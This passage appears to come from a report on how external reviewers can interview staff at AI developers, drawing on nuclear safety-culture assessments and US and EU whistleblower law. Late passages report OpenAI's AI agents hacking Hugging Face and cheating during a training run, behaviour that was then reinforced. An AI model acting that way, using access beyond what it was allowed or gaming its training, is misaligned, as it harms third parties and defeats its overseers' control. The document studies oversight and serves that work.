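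The reviewer starts with the open request in the first row and doesn't interrupt. The engineer mentions a call on Thursday afternoon. When she has finished, he asks her to think back to where she was when she joined the call and what was on her screen, and then to describe it. She remembers looking at the list of remaining runs while a product manager asked whether the results so far "pointed the same way". She answered that they did. Nobody asked which runs were left. She now recalls that they were the longest tasks, because she had put the quick ones first to get early results.

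The 60 runs were short tasks, not a random selection from the full test, so even if the model failed all of them, they are weak evidence of how it would do with more time. If they had been a random selection, 60 failures would have meant that the model's true success rate could still be as high as about 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level, compared with about 3% after 100 failures. The committee might reasonably have accepted that difference. A question about pressure from managers would probably not have uncovered how the runs were selected, since the engineer had felt none.

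The critical decision method is more useful with the committee's chair. The reviewer asks him to describe the meeting, corrects the timeline with him, and then stops at the point where the committee heard about the test. The reviewer asks what he knew about the missing runs, whether he considered waiting over the weekend, and what result in the first 60 runs would have made him wait. If he can't think of such a result, the test may have had no influence on the decision, even though the safety case cites it as evidence.

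### Reluctant witnesses, routine work and opinions

All of these gains depend on the witness being willing to talk. An engineer who has decided not to mention the call on Thursday can leave it out just as easily after picturing the room. People are often reluctant to take part in an interview that may expose their own performance to scrutiny. AHRQ's *Critical Incident Technique* notes this drawback in the older method on which Klein based his. Conversation management gives an interviewer more ways to press a resistant witness, but it doesn't address her reasons for resisting, and detecting lies is a separate problem.

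Routine work poses a different problem for memory because similar occasions blur together. *A Meta-Analysis of Differences in Children's Reports of Single and Repeated Events* (Woiwod, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2019) combined 31 experiments with 3,099 children. Children who had experienced an event repeatedly described one occasion less accurately than those who had experienced it once, when the researchers counted only correct details from that occasion. Adults may do better, but an engineer who has launched forty test runs is also likely to mix them up. She may correctly remember that someone skipped a check but misremember which release it was for.

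Witnesses can more easily recall an occasion that stood out, such as the first run after a change of tools or a run that failed at midnight. The reviewer can use the cognitive interview for that occasion and then ask how it differed from the usual ones. The answer is a guide to normal practice, but system logs or a few hours of watching people work will show more reliably how often they skip a check.

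Recreating the context can help an engineer remember what she believed about a model's risks on the day of its release, before she knew how it would behave in public. It can't improve her judgement of what the model will do next year. For such predictions, the wording of the question and the answers offered matter more, as they did in Anthropic's survey of 16 staff.

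## Safety culture interviews in nuclear power

A well-run interview about one release shows how a company handled that release, but whether it will handle the next one as well depends partly on its safety culture, the shared habits and assumptions that determine how much weight an organisation gives to safety. Nuclear regulators have questioned staff about these habits for decades. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, trace the term "safety culture" to the 1986 Chernobyl accident, after which advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concluded that formal procedures were not enough without a safety culture. US investigators had already blamed management more than hardware for the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

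### The corroded reactor at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, the operators of the Davis-Besse nuclear power station in Ohio discovered that boric acid had eaten a cavity into the steel head of the reactor vessel. The water that cools this type of reactor contains the acid. According to the NRC, heat and pressure can crack some of the metal parts, letting water seep out and evaporate. The acid left behind can corrode the steel.

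*Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* reports that a task force concluded the damage had been preventable. The owner had not made sure that safety problems got proper attention, and the NRC had failed to put together information it already had. In 2000, the NRC's resident inspector at the plant was shown a picture of rust and boric acid on the vessel head. Explaining why nobody had acted on the rust required studying the people involved, in addition to the engineers' work of measuring the cavity.

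The owner of Davis-Besse promised an independent evaluation of the plant's culture as part of its plan to restart the reactor. The result was Performance, Safety, and Health Associates' *Safety Culture Evaluation of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (2003). In February 2003, four consultants held 88 interviews of about an hour each, observed more than 50 meetings and other activities, and surveyed 661 of the plant's 830 permanent staff. They had asked for 96 interviews, and six of the eight that did not take place would have been with people in operations, the department that runs the reactor.

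Many interviewees said that raising safety issues was not a problem and had not been one in the past, and staff as a whole gave the plant a high score for attention to safety. But managers gave it a significantly higher score than other staff did, a gap the consultants had not typically seen at other nuclear plants that used the same survey. At meetings, junior people rarely volunteered information or challenged an assumption in front of senior managers, and people shared more information when those managers were absent.

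The consultants also compared the views of managers and staff. Senior managers thought staff saw any schedule as pressure to produce, but most staff said a meaningful schedule would help them. Senior managers believed they had accepted responsibility for the corrosion, but many interviewees disagreed. The consultants concluded that the characteristics of a strong safety culture were not yet clearly evident at Davis-Besse. A reviewer who had asked only whether people felt free to speak might have concluded the opposite.

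### Three levels of culture and five methods

The consultants used a model by the organisational psychologist Edgar Schein, which divides culture into three levels. Artefacts are what an outsider can see, such as policies and behaviour. Claimed values are what the organisation professes, such as in the motto "safety first". Basic assumptions are beliefs people take for granted, often without noticing. At an AI developer, the release checklist would be an artefact, and a promise never to rush a launch would be a claimed value. A basic assumption might be that any serious flaw in a model would have shown up by now. Staff are unlikely to state such a belief in an interview, so the reviewer has to infer it from what they say and do.

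The IAEA's *Performing Safety Culture Self-assessments* (2016) explains how to do this with five methods.

| Method | What it can show | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Document review | How the organisation intends to behave | Documents written to satisfy outsiders may not reflect real thinking |
| Survey | How views differ between groups and over time | Numbers look more precise than they are; a response rate below 70% weakens the results |
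| Observation | How people behave at work | People behave differently when watched |
| Focus groups | How colleagues influence one another | Dominant members and peer pressure distort the discussion |
| Interviews | How individuals reason, and how strongly they feel | Interviewees are not anonymous and may hold back |

The team analyses each method's results separately, because an assessor who has just seen a poor survey score will tend to hear complaints in every interview. Several people read the same interview notes and list the themes they find, then compare their lists and agree on what the interviews show. They do the same for the survey and the other methods. They then combine the results, looking for contradictions as well as agreement, and may hold a few more interviews to resolve a discrepancy. The IAEA admits that it is hard to keep the analyses separate when the same small team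 is using several methods at once.

Up to this point the team only describes the culture, and it has to finalise that description before judging the culture against the IAEA's standard. The standard has five characteristics: people clearly value safety, leadership for safety is clear, accountability is clear, safety is part of every activity, and the organisation keeps learning.

An invented plant in the IAEA's guidance illustrates the difference between description and judgement. A junior mechanic says he reported a costly mistake and was surprised when the plant manager thanked him. The maintenance manager says he has told supervisors to note who returns late from lunchtime walks and to warn anyone who does it repeatedly, although the company's health programme encourages these walks. The description is that managers disagree about when to discipline people, from which the assessor judges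 that staff may not know what behaviour is acceptable. An assessor who judged each story as it came in would probably have praised the first and ignored the second.

The IAEA suggests interviewing 5–10% of the staff concerned. For a typical assessment, this means about 20 semi-structured interviews and 15 unstructured ones. The semi-structured interviews follow a list of themes and last around two hours. The unstructured ones last about an hour and a half, and the interviewee largely directs the conversation. Interviewees range from the plant manager to contractors' workers and union representatives. Interviewers promise not to attribute anything to individuals, and explain that there are no right answers and that speaking frankly will have no repercussions.

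Most interviewers in such a self-assessment work at the same plant, so they should not question their own friends, bosses or subordinates. Insiders build rapport more easily, but the IAEA thinks outsiders are better at noticing who holds power and which subjects people avoid, because they don't share the plant's unspoken understandings. This favours outside interviewers when a review has to find out whether junior staff can contradict senior ones.

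### The US regulator's own assessment

When a plant's performance has declined badly, the NRC can send its own assessors under Inspection Procedure 95003, the source of the sampling rules described earlier. They look for ten traits, including a questioning attitude, respect at work and decisions that put safety first. The assessors start with the third-party assessment that the plant arranged, which helps them decide what to examine more closely. They also read a sample of performance reviews and the documents that explain how managers earn bonuses.

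At least two assessors must examine each trait independently, using at least two methods. The NRC does not run its own survey, but its assessors check whether the plant's survey was sound. Assessors who rely mainly on observation for a trait should watch at least 25 relevant activities in a week. They can also use interviews, documents and observation to see how a single event, such as a controversial dismissal, affected people's willingness to speak.

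Group interviews last 90 to 120 minutes. If a supervisor joins a group of ordinary workers, the assessors ask the supervisor to leave and offer a private meeting. They promise to avoid attributing remarks to individuals as far as possible, and to destroy the records of who took part. They tell participants that the NRC expects nobody to suffer retaliation for cooperating. Because colleagues can hear everything, the NRC advises against group interviews on sensitive topics or where participants worry about confidentiality.

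The NRC disregards low morale unless it contributes significantly to weaknesses in the safety culture, and treats dislike of a particular manager's style in much the same way. Reviewers of AI developers could use this rule too, since engineers may resent a reorganisation and still test as carefully as before, and a contented team may be careless.

One of the ten traits is an environment for raising concerns, which the industry calls a safety conscious work environment. *An Empirical Analysis of Human Performance and Nuclear Safety Culture* defines this as one that encourages employees to raise safety concerns with managers and the NRC without fear of harassment or retaliation. It is only part of safety culture, and many people at Davis-Besse, including top managers, were confused by the distinction. Staff who feel free to report every problem they notice may still fail to recognise rust as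 a problem.

The NRC's assessors ask where the interviewee would go with a safety issue, and they must not suggest any options. They then ask about each channel, including whether the interviewee has used it and whether the response was adequate. The questions below are paraphrased, and the versions for AI developers are suggestions.

| Question | What the answer can reveal | A version for an AI developer |
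|---|---|---|
| What frustrates you about your job? (IAEA) | Obstacles that people have stopped reporting | What makes it hard to test a model properly? |
| What three things would you change for safety if you ran the plant for a day? (IAEA) | Known weaknesses that nobody has fixed | What would you change before the next release if it were up to you? |
| Where would you take a safety issue? (NRC) | Which channels people know and trust | Whom would you tell if a test result looked wrong the night before a launch? |
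| Have you ever refused overtime because you were too tired to be safe, and how did your supervisor react? (NRC) | Whether people can put safety ahead of the schedule | Have you ever asked for more time to finish a test, and what happened? |
| Which lists of problems do people keep outside the official system, and why? (NRC) | Problems missing from the official record | Which known faults in the model appear only in chat messages or private notes? |

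A poor safety culture does not in itself break the rules. Lochbaum (2014), in *NRC and Safety Culture*, criticises the regulator's 2011 policy statement for describing a positive safety culture as important without requiring plant owners to have one.

### Do culture scores predict safety?

The largest test of this in the US nuclear industry used a survey. In the summer of 2010, Morrow and colleagues invited 6,333 randomly selected workers to rate 110 statements about their plants on a seven-point scale, and later kept the 60 most useful. They got 2,876 usable responses from 63 sites, 97% of those operating in the country. They compared each site's average score with 11 measures of its performance in 2010 and again in 2011.

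Sites with higher safety culture scores generally performed better. They tended to have fewer unplanned reactor shutdowns, with a correlation of −0.37 in the year of the survey and −0.27 in the next (on a scale from −1 to 1). The overall score correlated significantly with six of the performance measures in 2010 and seven in 2011, with values between −0.26 and −0.45. If culture scores were unrelated to performance, only about one of the 22 comparisons would be expected to reach significance.

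These relationships are moderate. With 63 sites, a measured correlation of −0.37 is compatible with a true value from about −0.13 to −0.57. If both measures followed a bell curve, the better-scoring of two randomly chosen plants would have fewer shutdowns about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A correlation of this size is useful for deciding where to inspect first, but it is far too weak a basis for certifying that a particular plant is safe.

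The direction of causation is also uncertain. Frequent shutdowns could lead staff to rate their plant's culture lower, and Morrow and colleagues say their data can't establish causation. Several of the performance measures depend on the judgement of NRC inspectors, who may have noticed the same attitudes that staff reported in the survey. The results for shutdowns and impurities in the plants' water systems are less open to this objection. Impurities had the strongest correlation with the overall score, −0.45 in 2011.

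Of the people invited, 48% responded, below the 70% that the IAEA recommends. The rate of workplace accidents that injured staff did not correlate significantly with the overall score in either year. *Surveys of organizational culture and safety culture in nuclear power* reports that the specialised safety culture scale in an older survey did not distinguish between groups at a plant that researchers expected to differ.

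Sites where staff reported more of a questioning attitude around them sent the NRC fewer allegations, with correlations of −0.41 in 2010 and −0.48 in 2011. Statements about personal responsibility, such as "it is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns", were nearly useless for comparing plants because almost everyone strongly agreed with them (the average score was 6.54 out of 7). Reviewers should therefore ask staff what their colleagues do when a test fails, since very few people will say that they themselves don't care about safety.

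None of this directly validates interviews. Morrow and colleagues tested a standard questionnaire, which gives everyone the same statements and produces a numerical score. Interviews can explain why a score is low, but no comparable study has shown that an assessor's conclusions from interviews predict how a plant will perform. There is also no agreed score that separates a healthy culture from an unhealthy one.

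### Conflicting findings at Hanford

Assessors can reach very different conclusions about the same workforce. Bechtel was building a radioactive waste treatment plant for the US Department of Energy at Hanford, in Washington state. An early review reported that most staff interviewed were comfortable raising safety concerns, and that Bechtel and its subcontractors had established the framework for a strong safety culture.

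In June 2011, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal watchdog, disagreed, finding that the project had a "chilled atmosphere adverse to safety" and that managers at both the department and the contractor suppressed technical dissent (Parsons, *Status of DOE/Richland Operations Office Safety Culture*, 2012). Bechtel replied in a statement published by KNKX (2011) that many evaluations had already assessed the culture's strengths and weaknesses. KNKX's *Hanford employees told to 'reach out' with safety concerns* (2011) reports that the department rejected the description of the culture as "flawed" but promised improvements, including ombudsmen and meetings with staff.

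The Department of Energy's own review then found significant concerns among both federal and contractor employees. The department published the results in early 2012, according to Exchange Monitor's *Weapons Complex Vol. 25 No. 42*. It also ordered assessments of five other large nuclear projects to see whether they had similar problems.

The early review and the watchdog may both have accurately reported what they heard. "Most staff are comfortable" is compatible with a serious problem among the few engineers who disagree with a design. People who are afraid to raise concerns may also hide that fear from an interviewer. If 30% of a workforce were afraid and half of them hid it, 85% would still say they were comfortable. A reviewer should therefore report the answers of people who have opposed a decision separately, and ask what happened to them afterwards.

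### What carries over to AI developers

Much of the method can also be used at AI developers. A reviewer can compare managers' answers with those of their staff, analyse interviews before looking at survey results, and observe whether people speak more freely in release meetings when executives are absent. The Davis-Besse consultants learned a lot from such comparisons in a few weeks.

Departures from procedure are harder to judge at an AI developer than at a nuclear plant. Nuclear plants have stable written procedures, some of which staff must follow word for word, so a skipped step is usually significant. An AI developer may rewrite its testing process for every new model, and staff may skip a step because it no longer makes sense. The reviewer therefore first has to establish which rules staff believed were in force at the time.

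Nuclear plants also have resident inspectors, who see ordinary work all year. The METR employees with desks at Anthropic are the closest equivalent, but they are there by agreement with the company, which can require redactions. Being on site does not guarantee that an inspector will catch a problem. The resident inspector at Davis-Besse had seen the picture of the rust.

The biggest difference is enforcement after a bad assessment. A nuclear plant needs a licence, and the NRC can order it to shut down. A special inspection letter from the NRC (2004) describes how the regulator checked the corrective actions of Davis-Besse's owner and its tools for monitoring safety culture. The NRC later reviewed 20 independent assessments of the plant, and was not satisfied that the owner had fixed the organisational problems until 2009, seven years after the discovery. An AI developer that commissions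 a culture assessment can usually continue as before, whatever the result. A contract could partly make up for this by committing the company in advance to a repeat assessment and to publishing both sets of results.

AI reviewers also lack comparison data. The Davis-Besse consultants had results from other plants, so they knew that the gap between managers and staff was unusual. Even if all six companies that promised the White House an external audit ran the same survey, a correlation between culture and safety would have to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant. The relationships in the nuclear study were about half that strong. Morrow and colleagues also don't know whether their results apply to other industries.

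Reviewers can compare teams within a company, or the same team over time. The IAEA suggests a comprehensive assessment every two or three years because it considers culture slow to change. That interval is too long for a developer that releases several models a year and may have hired half its staff since the last assessment. Asking staff the same few questions after each major release would show sooner whether they had stopped challenging decisions.

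## What staff are legally free to tell a reviewer

An engineer who wants to tell a reviewer that her colleagues have stopped challenging decisions may not know whether her contract allows it. The company presumably agreed to some disclosure when it invited the reviewer and scheduled the interview, but it may never have said how much. She can probably describe the test she ran. It is less clear whether she may mention an unannounced model or an argument about the launch date, so a cautious person will leave both out. Whistleblower laws give her little help because they mostly protect reports to managers and authorities, not to private reviewers.

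### The duties that bind AI staff

A nondisclosure agreement is a contract that forbids a person from revealing specified information. At an AI developer, it can cover almost everything an employee learns at work.

Trade secret law applies even without such a contract. In the US, a trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Since 2016, federal law has given immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. That immunity doesn't cover answering a private reviewer's questions. But disclosure with the owner's consent is lawful, so the company can solve this problem by consenting in writing.

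A non-disparagement clause bars a person from criticising the company, even truthfully and without revealing any secret. An engineer may break such a clause just by calling the release process careless. These clauses are still in use. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rates Meta's whistleblowing policy as reasonable in quality but undermined by the company's active enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement.

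A breach can cost staff a lot of money. Developers pay many of them partly in shares or similar units, and the contract may let the company cancel these or block their sale.

Export and security rules are different because the company cannot waive them. Under US export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export even if both people are in California. The government has already applied export controls to AI models. The Future of Life Institute reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release. A reviewer with an international team therefore needs to know before the interviews which subjects these rules cover.

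### OpenAI's exit agreements in 2024

When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked him to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. He refused, putting at risk nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The agreement also barred signers from acknowledging that it existed, so an outsider could not easily tell why a former employee was keeping quiet.

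OpenAI backed down in May 2024, after the news site Vox revealed the terms. It told former staff that it had not cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not. It also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it unless the clause bound both sides. They still had to keep confidential information secret.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, objecting that sweeping confidentiality terms kept them from speaking about the risks they saw. Sayidali and colleagues explain that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help these employees because those laws protect reports of illegal conduct, and the risks they feared weren't yet illegal. The signatories asked companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board,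 with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation. Several legislatures have since acted on the requests concerning boards and regulators, but they have mostly left it to companies to decide whether staff can go to an independent organisation, a category that would have covered many private reviewers.

### Who may receive a protected disclosure

| Law | Status in December 2026 | People protected | Protected recipients | Does it protect an answer to a private reviewer? |
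|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues with power to investigate | No |
| California, general whistleblower law | In force | All employees who report a violation of law | Government agencies, public bodies holding an inquiry, managers, colleagues with power to investigate | No |
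| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The same group as SB 53 | The same as SB 53, plus the state's emergency management agency | No |
| New York, general whistleblower law | In force | Employees and contractors | Supervisors and public bodies | No |
| EU whistleblower directive | Covers breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 | Workers, contractors, former staff and others | Internal channels and authorities; the public in limited cases | Possibly, if the reviewer runs the company's internal channel |
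| US securities rule 21F-17 | In force | Anyone with information about a possible securities violation | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | No |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Bill | Current and former employees, contractors | Managers, attorney general, regulators, law enforcement, Congress | Probably not |

California's SB 53 (whistleblower section reproduced by FindLaw) protects covered employees' disclosures about violations of the law's AI provisions or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Developers may not use a contract to prevent these disclosures or punish employees for making them. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits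 a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

Who counts as a covered employee under SB 53 is unclear. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says the definition could include anyone who works on information security, or only the few safety team members who deal with catastrophic risk. Contractors are excluded, although developers often hire them to attack and evaluate models. According to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, early drafts were broader, and legislators removed a provision on third-party auditing.

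SB 53 nevertheless gives other employees something new to report. It forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and California's general law lets any employee report a violation to a government agency. An engineer who knows that her company's published safety report conceals a failed test could tell the attorney general, whether or not she is a covered employee. If the company punished her, she could sue. However, the state's own fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which a developer at SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold takes in in less than eleven minutes.

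### Illinois requires an audit but does not mention interviews

Illinois's SB 315 is the first US law to require independent safety audits of large developers. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, and the annual audits begin in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the company to give the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit. The Act does not mention interviews or require staff to answer questions.

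An auditor could still make a good case for interviews. The Act requires audits to follow generally accepted auditing standards, and financial auditors routinely question staff. The auditor must also assess in detail the company's internal controls and whether senior staff have the power to carry them out, which would be hard to do from documents alone. But a company could refuse by arguing that an employee's memory is not a "material", and no court has decided the question.

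Even if the company agrees to interviews, the Act doesn't list the auditor among the people who may receive a protected disclosure. An employee who told the state's emergency management agency about a dangerous flaw would be protected, but would have no protection for telling the auditor that the same Act requires. Enforcement is also weak, because the Act sets no fine for retaliation and creates no right to sue. An employee would have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act. California, by contrast, lets covered employees sue over retaliation and recover their legal fees, as Wilson Sonsini notes.

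New York's RAISE Act, which became law in December 2025, has no audit requirement. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* lists whistleblower protections among the obligations in all three states, but New York's general whistleblower law is probably more useful. The Institute for Law & AI notes that it covers contractors and protects warnings about significant harm to even one person. In September 2026 the state's attorney general invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a portal that accepts anonymous complaints (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026). None of this covers a conversation with a reviewer hired by the company.

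### Europe, securities law and the federal bill

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects a wide range of people, including contractors, job applicants and relatives who might face retaliation for someone else's report. The AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of that Act. They can report to an authority or through an internal channel, which an outside party may run. A developer could therefore appoint its reviewer to run the channel, which would give staff in the EU a reasonable claim to protection when they report a breach to the reviewer. This would not cover everything said in an interview, since an engineer who says that a lawful test was too easy is not reporting a breach. The rules also vary between member states.

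Rule 21F-17 prohibits impeding anyone from contacting the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. It could protect an employee who tells the SEC that a developer misled its investors about a safety problem, but it would not cover telling a private reviewer the same thing.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would create federal whistleblower protection specific to AI. Senators introduced it on 15 May 2025, and it went to committee (U.S. Congress, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). The National Whistleblower Center was still campaigning for it in mid-October 2026, and it does not appear to have passed since.

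*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) describes a bill that would stop a company from enforcing a nondisclosure agreement against someone who has made a protected disclosure. The bill would also protect people who assist in "any investigation or judicial or administrative action" connected with such a disclosure. An employee might argue that a private safety review is an investigation, but the argument would be weaker if nobody had already reported anything to a manager or an authority, which is usually the case in a routine review.

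Gitau and colleagues also point out that the bill leaves out staff of independent evaluation organisations, who have no employment relationship with the developer they test. A reviewer who learns of a serious violation in an interview and reports it may therefore have no more protection than the employee who revealed it.

Some newer federal proposals would change the reviewer's legal position. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three, none of which would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. These evaluators would presumably count as a "federal authority" under California's SB 53, so covered employees could tell them about a catastrophic risk with legal protection. The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills rely on independent verification organisations, and employees who spoke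 to them would still lack that protection unless Congress added those organisations to the list of protected recipients.

### Where protection ends

In the invented release, the biological test crashed in a fifth of its attempts. If the engineer is a covered employee in California and the crashes give her reasonable cause to believe that the model poses a catastrophic risk, SB 53 bars the company from punishing her for telling her manager or the attorney general. The law does not protect her if she tells only the reviewer, even though the company asked her to attend the interview.

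Telling her manager first would give her only limited protection. If the company later dismissed her, she would have to show that her report to the manager contributed to the decision. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. It might cite the interview, arguing that she had revealed confidential information to an outsider. A court might reject that argument because the company had arranged the interview, but she would have to go to court to find out.

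Most of what a reviewer wants to hear is even less likely to qualify for legal protection. An informal practice, such as two people both signing off on conversations that only one of them has read, may involve no lawbreaking and no demonstrable catastrophic risk. The same is true of a committee member's doubts about a launch.

*Whistleblower Protection Should Follow the Warning* (Politics and Rights Review, 2026) argues that protection should depend on the warning, not on the channel a worker uses. Legislators have a reason to limit the channels, because protecting disclosures to anyone would also protect an employee who described a training method to a competitor. That reason is weak when the company has chosen the recipient and bound it to secrecy. A law could protect disclosures to reviewers the company has engaged without protecting disclosures to everyone.

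These conversations will probably become more common as the six companies that made the pledge to the White House hire their external auditors. Unless those auditors negotiate better terms, staff will have to answer questions under their existing contracts.

### What a company may reasonably keep secret

A developer has good reasons not to release its staff from every duty of confidentiality. Homewood and colleagues single out the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because a thief who copies them has the model. They also mention know-how about training, which is largely in the heads of the people a reviewer interviews. An engineer might disclose it without noticing while explaining why a test took so long. Other sensitive subjects include security weaknesses and release schedules.

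Some secrets protect the public as well as the company. A detailed account of how testers got past a model's biological safeguards would help someone who wants to do the same. Test questions lose much of their value once developers can train on them.

A developer may also have promised to keep a chip supplier's or customer's information confidential, in which case it can't let staff disclose that information without the other party's agreement. Contractors may have signed a separate confidentiality agreement with the firm that employs them, and would then need that firm's permission too.

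These are reasons to restrict who hears an answer and what the reviewer may publish. They seldom justify keeping a reviewer from learning that a test failed or that staff disagreed about a release.

### A written waiver

The practical remedy is for the company to sign a waiver before the interviews and send it to everyone the reviewer might question. The sample wording below would need legal review and changes for each country.

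| Clause | Sample wording | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | "Staff may speak to the reviewers named in Annex A." | The permission does not extend to competitors or journalists. |
| Subjects | "They may discuss any test, safeguard, incident or decision connected with Model X, including their own opinions and disagreements." | Opinions are what a non-disparagement clause restricts. |
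| Period | "This waiver covers interviews from 1 March to 31 May and follow-up questions for 90 days afterwards. The company may not withdraw it for statements already made." | People often remember more after an interview. |
| Release | "The company consents to these disclosures and will not enforce any confidentiality or non-disparagement duty against them." | Consent also deals with trade secret law. |
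| Exclusions | "Staff will not share model weights, passwords or information that the law forbids them to disclose. They may say that an exclusion prevents a full answer." | The reviewer learns that an answer is incomplete. |
| No retaliation | "The company will not penalise anyone for taking part, including through pay, equity, references or visa sponsorship." | Dismissal is only one way to punish someone. |
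| Burden of proof | "If the company takes action against a participant within 90 days, it must prove that it had an independent reason." | An employee can rarely prove a manager's motive. |
| Enforcement | "Every participant, including contractors and former staff, may enforce this waiver directly." | Otherwise only the reviewer might be able to sue. |

Several of these terms, including the 90-day presumption and the protection of equity and visa status, adapt changes that Gitau and colleagues recommend for the federal bill. A contract can introduce them without waiting for Congress. The waiver should not protect deliberate lies, and it should state that employees keep all their rights to contact the authorities.

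The subjects clause will probably cause the most argument. A company will prefer a short list of topics, but the reviewer often doesn't know in advance which topics matter. If the waiver covers only "the biological evaluation", an engineer may hesitate to mention that the same software crashed during the cybersecurity tests. It is safer to permit everything connected with the release and list the exceptions. The company can ask for a security specialist to be on call for borderline questions, provided the specialist does not sit in on the interview.

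A waiver gives employees a claim against the company if it retaliates, but pursuing a claim is slower and less certain than keeping their jobs, and staff may not trust the waiver. It also cannot stop a court from demanding the reviewer's notes.

### The reviewer's own nondisclosure agreement

A reviewer may be unable to publish what staff are legally free to say. Reviewers usually sign a nondisclosure agreement too, and that agreement may classify everything heard in an interview as confidential. The company could then remove a serious fault from the report before publication, even if an engineer had revealed it and the reviewer had confirmed it in the logs. If the agreement also makes the redactions confidential, readers won't know that anything is missing.

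A narrow scope can have the same effect. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* describes METR's independent review, published in August 2026, of an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The terms agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour had arisen during training. OpenAI published its own account the same day, acknowledging growing rates of complex cheating during a training run and stating that "This behavior was subsequently reinforced". The public therefore had only the company's account of what happened in training.

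Sometimes the whole result stays private. MINT Lab also reports that the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, led by Miles Brundage, tested a Google model in 2026 without showing Google its questions. The institute gave Google the results in a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score. This is defensible for a pilot meant to test the method, but the public learned only that an evaluation had taken place.

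The Illinois law partly deals with this problem. From 2028, developers must publish a summary and a redacted copy of each audit report within 30 days of receiving it. As far as secrecy permits, they must also describe each redaction and give the reason for it. But the law also lets companies impose confidentiality requirements on the auditor and restrict note-taking. If the attorney general or the emergency management agency asks for the report, the company may make the permitted redactions before providing it. If the auditor's notes reach either office, they are exempt from public records requests, which gives interviewees some privacy.

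A reviewer can negotiate better terms before signing. The agreement could exclude the reviewer's conclusions from its definition of confidential information, and allow redactions only for listed reasons and within a fixed number of days. It could also let the reviewer publish the scope of the review, including any subject the company ruled out, and disclose that a redaction affects a conclusion whenever one does. METR obtained that last right for its November 2026 study of Anthropic.

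The most important exception would let the reviewer report a suspected violation or a serious danger to the authorities without the company's permission. The company could reasonably ask the reviewer to report confidentially and leave out technical details the authority doesn't need. Interviewees should be told about this exception before the interview, because they may have agreed to help a private review without agreeing to be witnesses in an official investigation.

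## Fear of retaliation and what it does to answers

An engineer whose company has signed a waiver may still decide that an honest answer isn't worth the risk. She might leave out crashed test runs, or describe a bitter argument about the launch date as a useful discussion. Self-censorship means withholding or softening what you know because of the consequences you expect. It is hard to notice because a frightened interviewee can sound much like one who has nothing to report.

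### Why staff hold back

Homewood and colleagues attribute self-censorship in reviews to fear of peers and managers, a belief that speaking up will change nothing, pay, and legal worries. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin had found the first two when they interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003). Of those employees, 85% remembered at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. Their reasons included fear of being seen in a bad light (30%), fear of damaging a relationship (27.5%), a feeling that speaking up was pointless (25%) and fear of punishment (22.5%). The order is uncertain because the sample is so small, but the results suggest that a promise not to dismiss anyone would not address some of the most common fears.

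Whistleblowers often report retaliation. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010) examines 216 alleged frauds at large US companies. In 82% of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, that person alleged being fired, forced out or given significantly different duties. Those employees had exposed fraud, so the figure greatly overstates the risk of retaliation for a confidential interview about a safety test. But staff hear about such cases and seldom hear about interviews that had no consequences.

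Staff at OpenAI had a recent reason to think that warnings achieve little. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter to the company from 20 House Democrats. According to the letter, which cites The New York Times, two employees had warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A reviewer can address this sense of futility by telling interviewees afterwards what the company changed because of the review.

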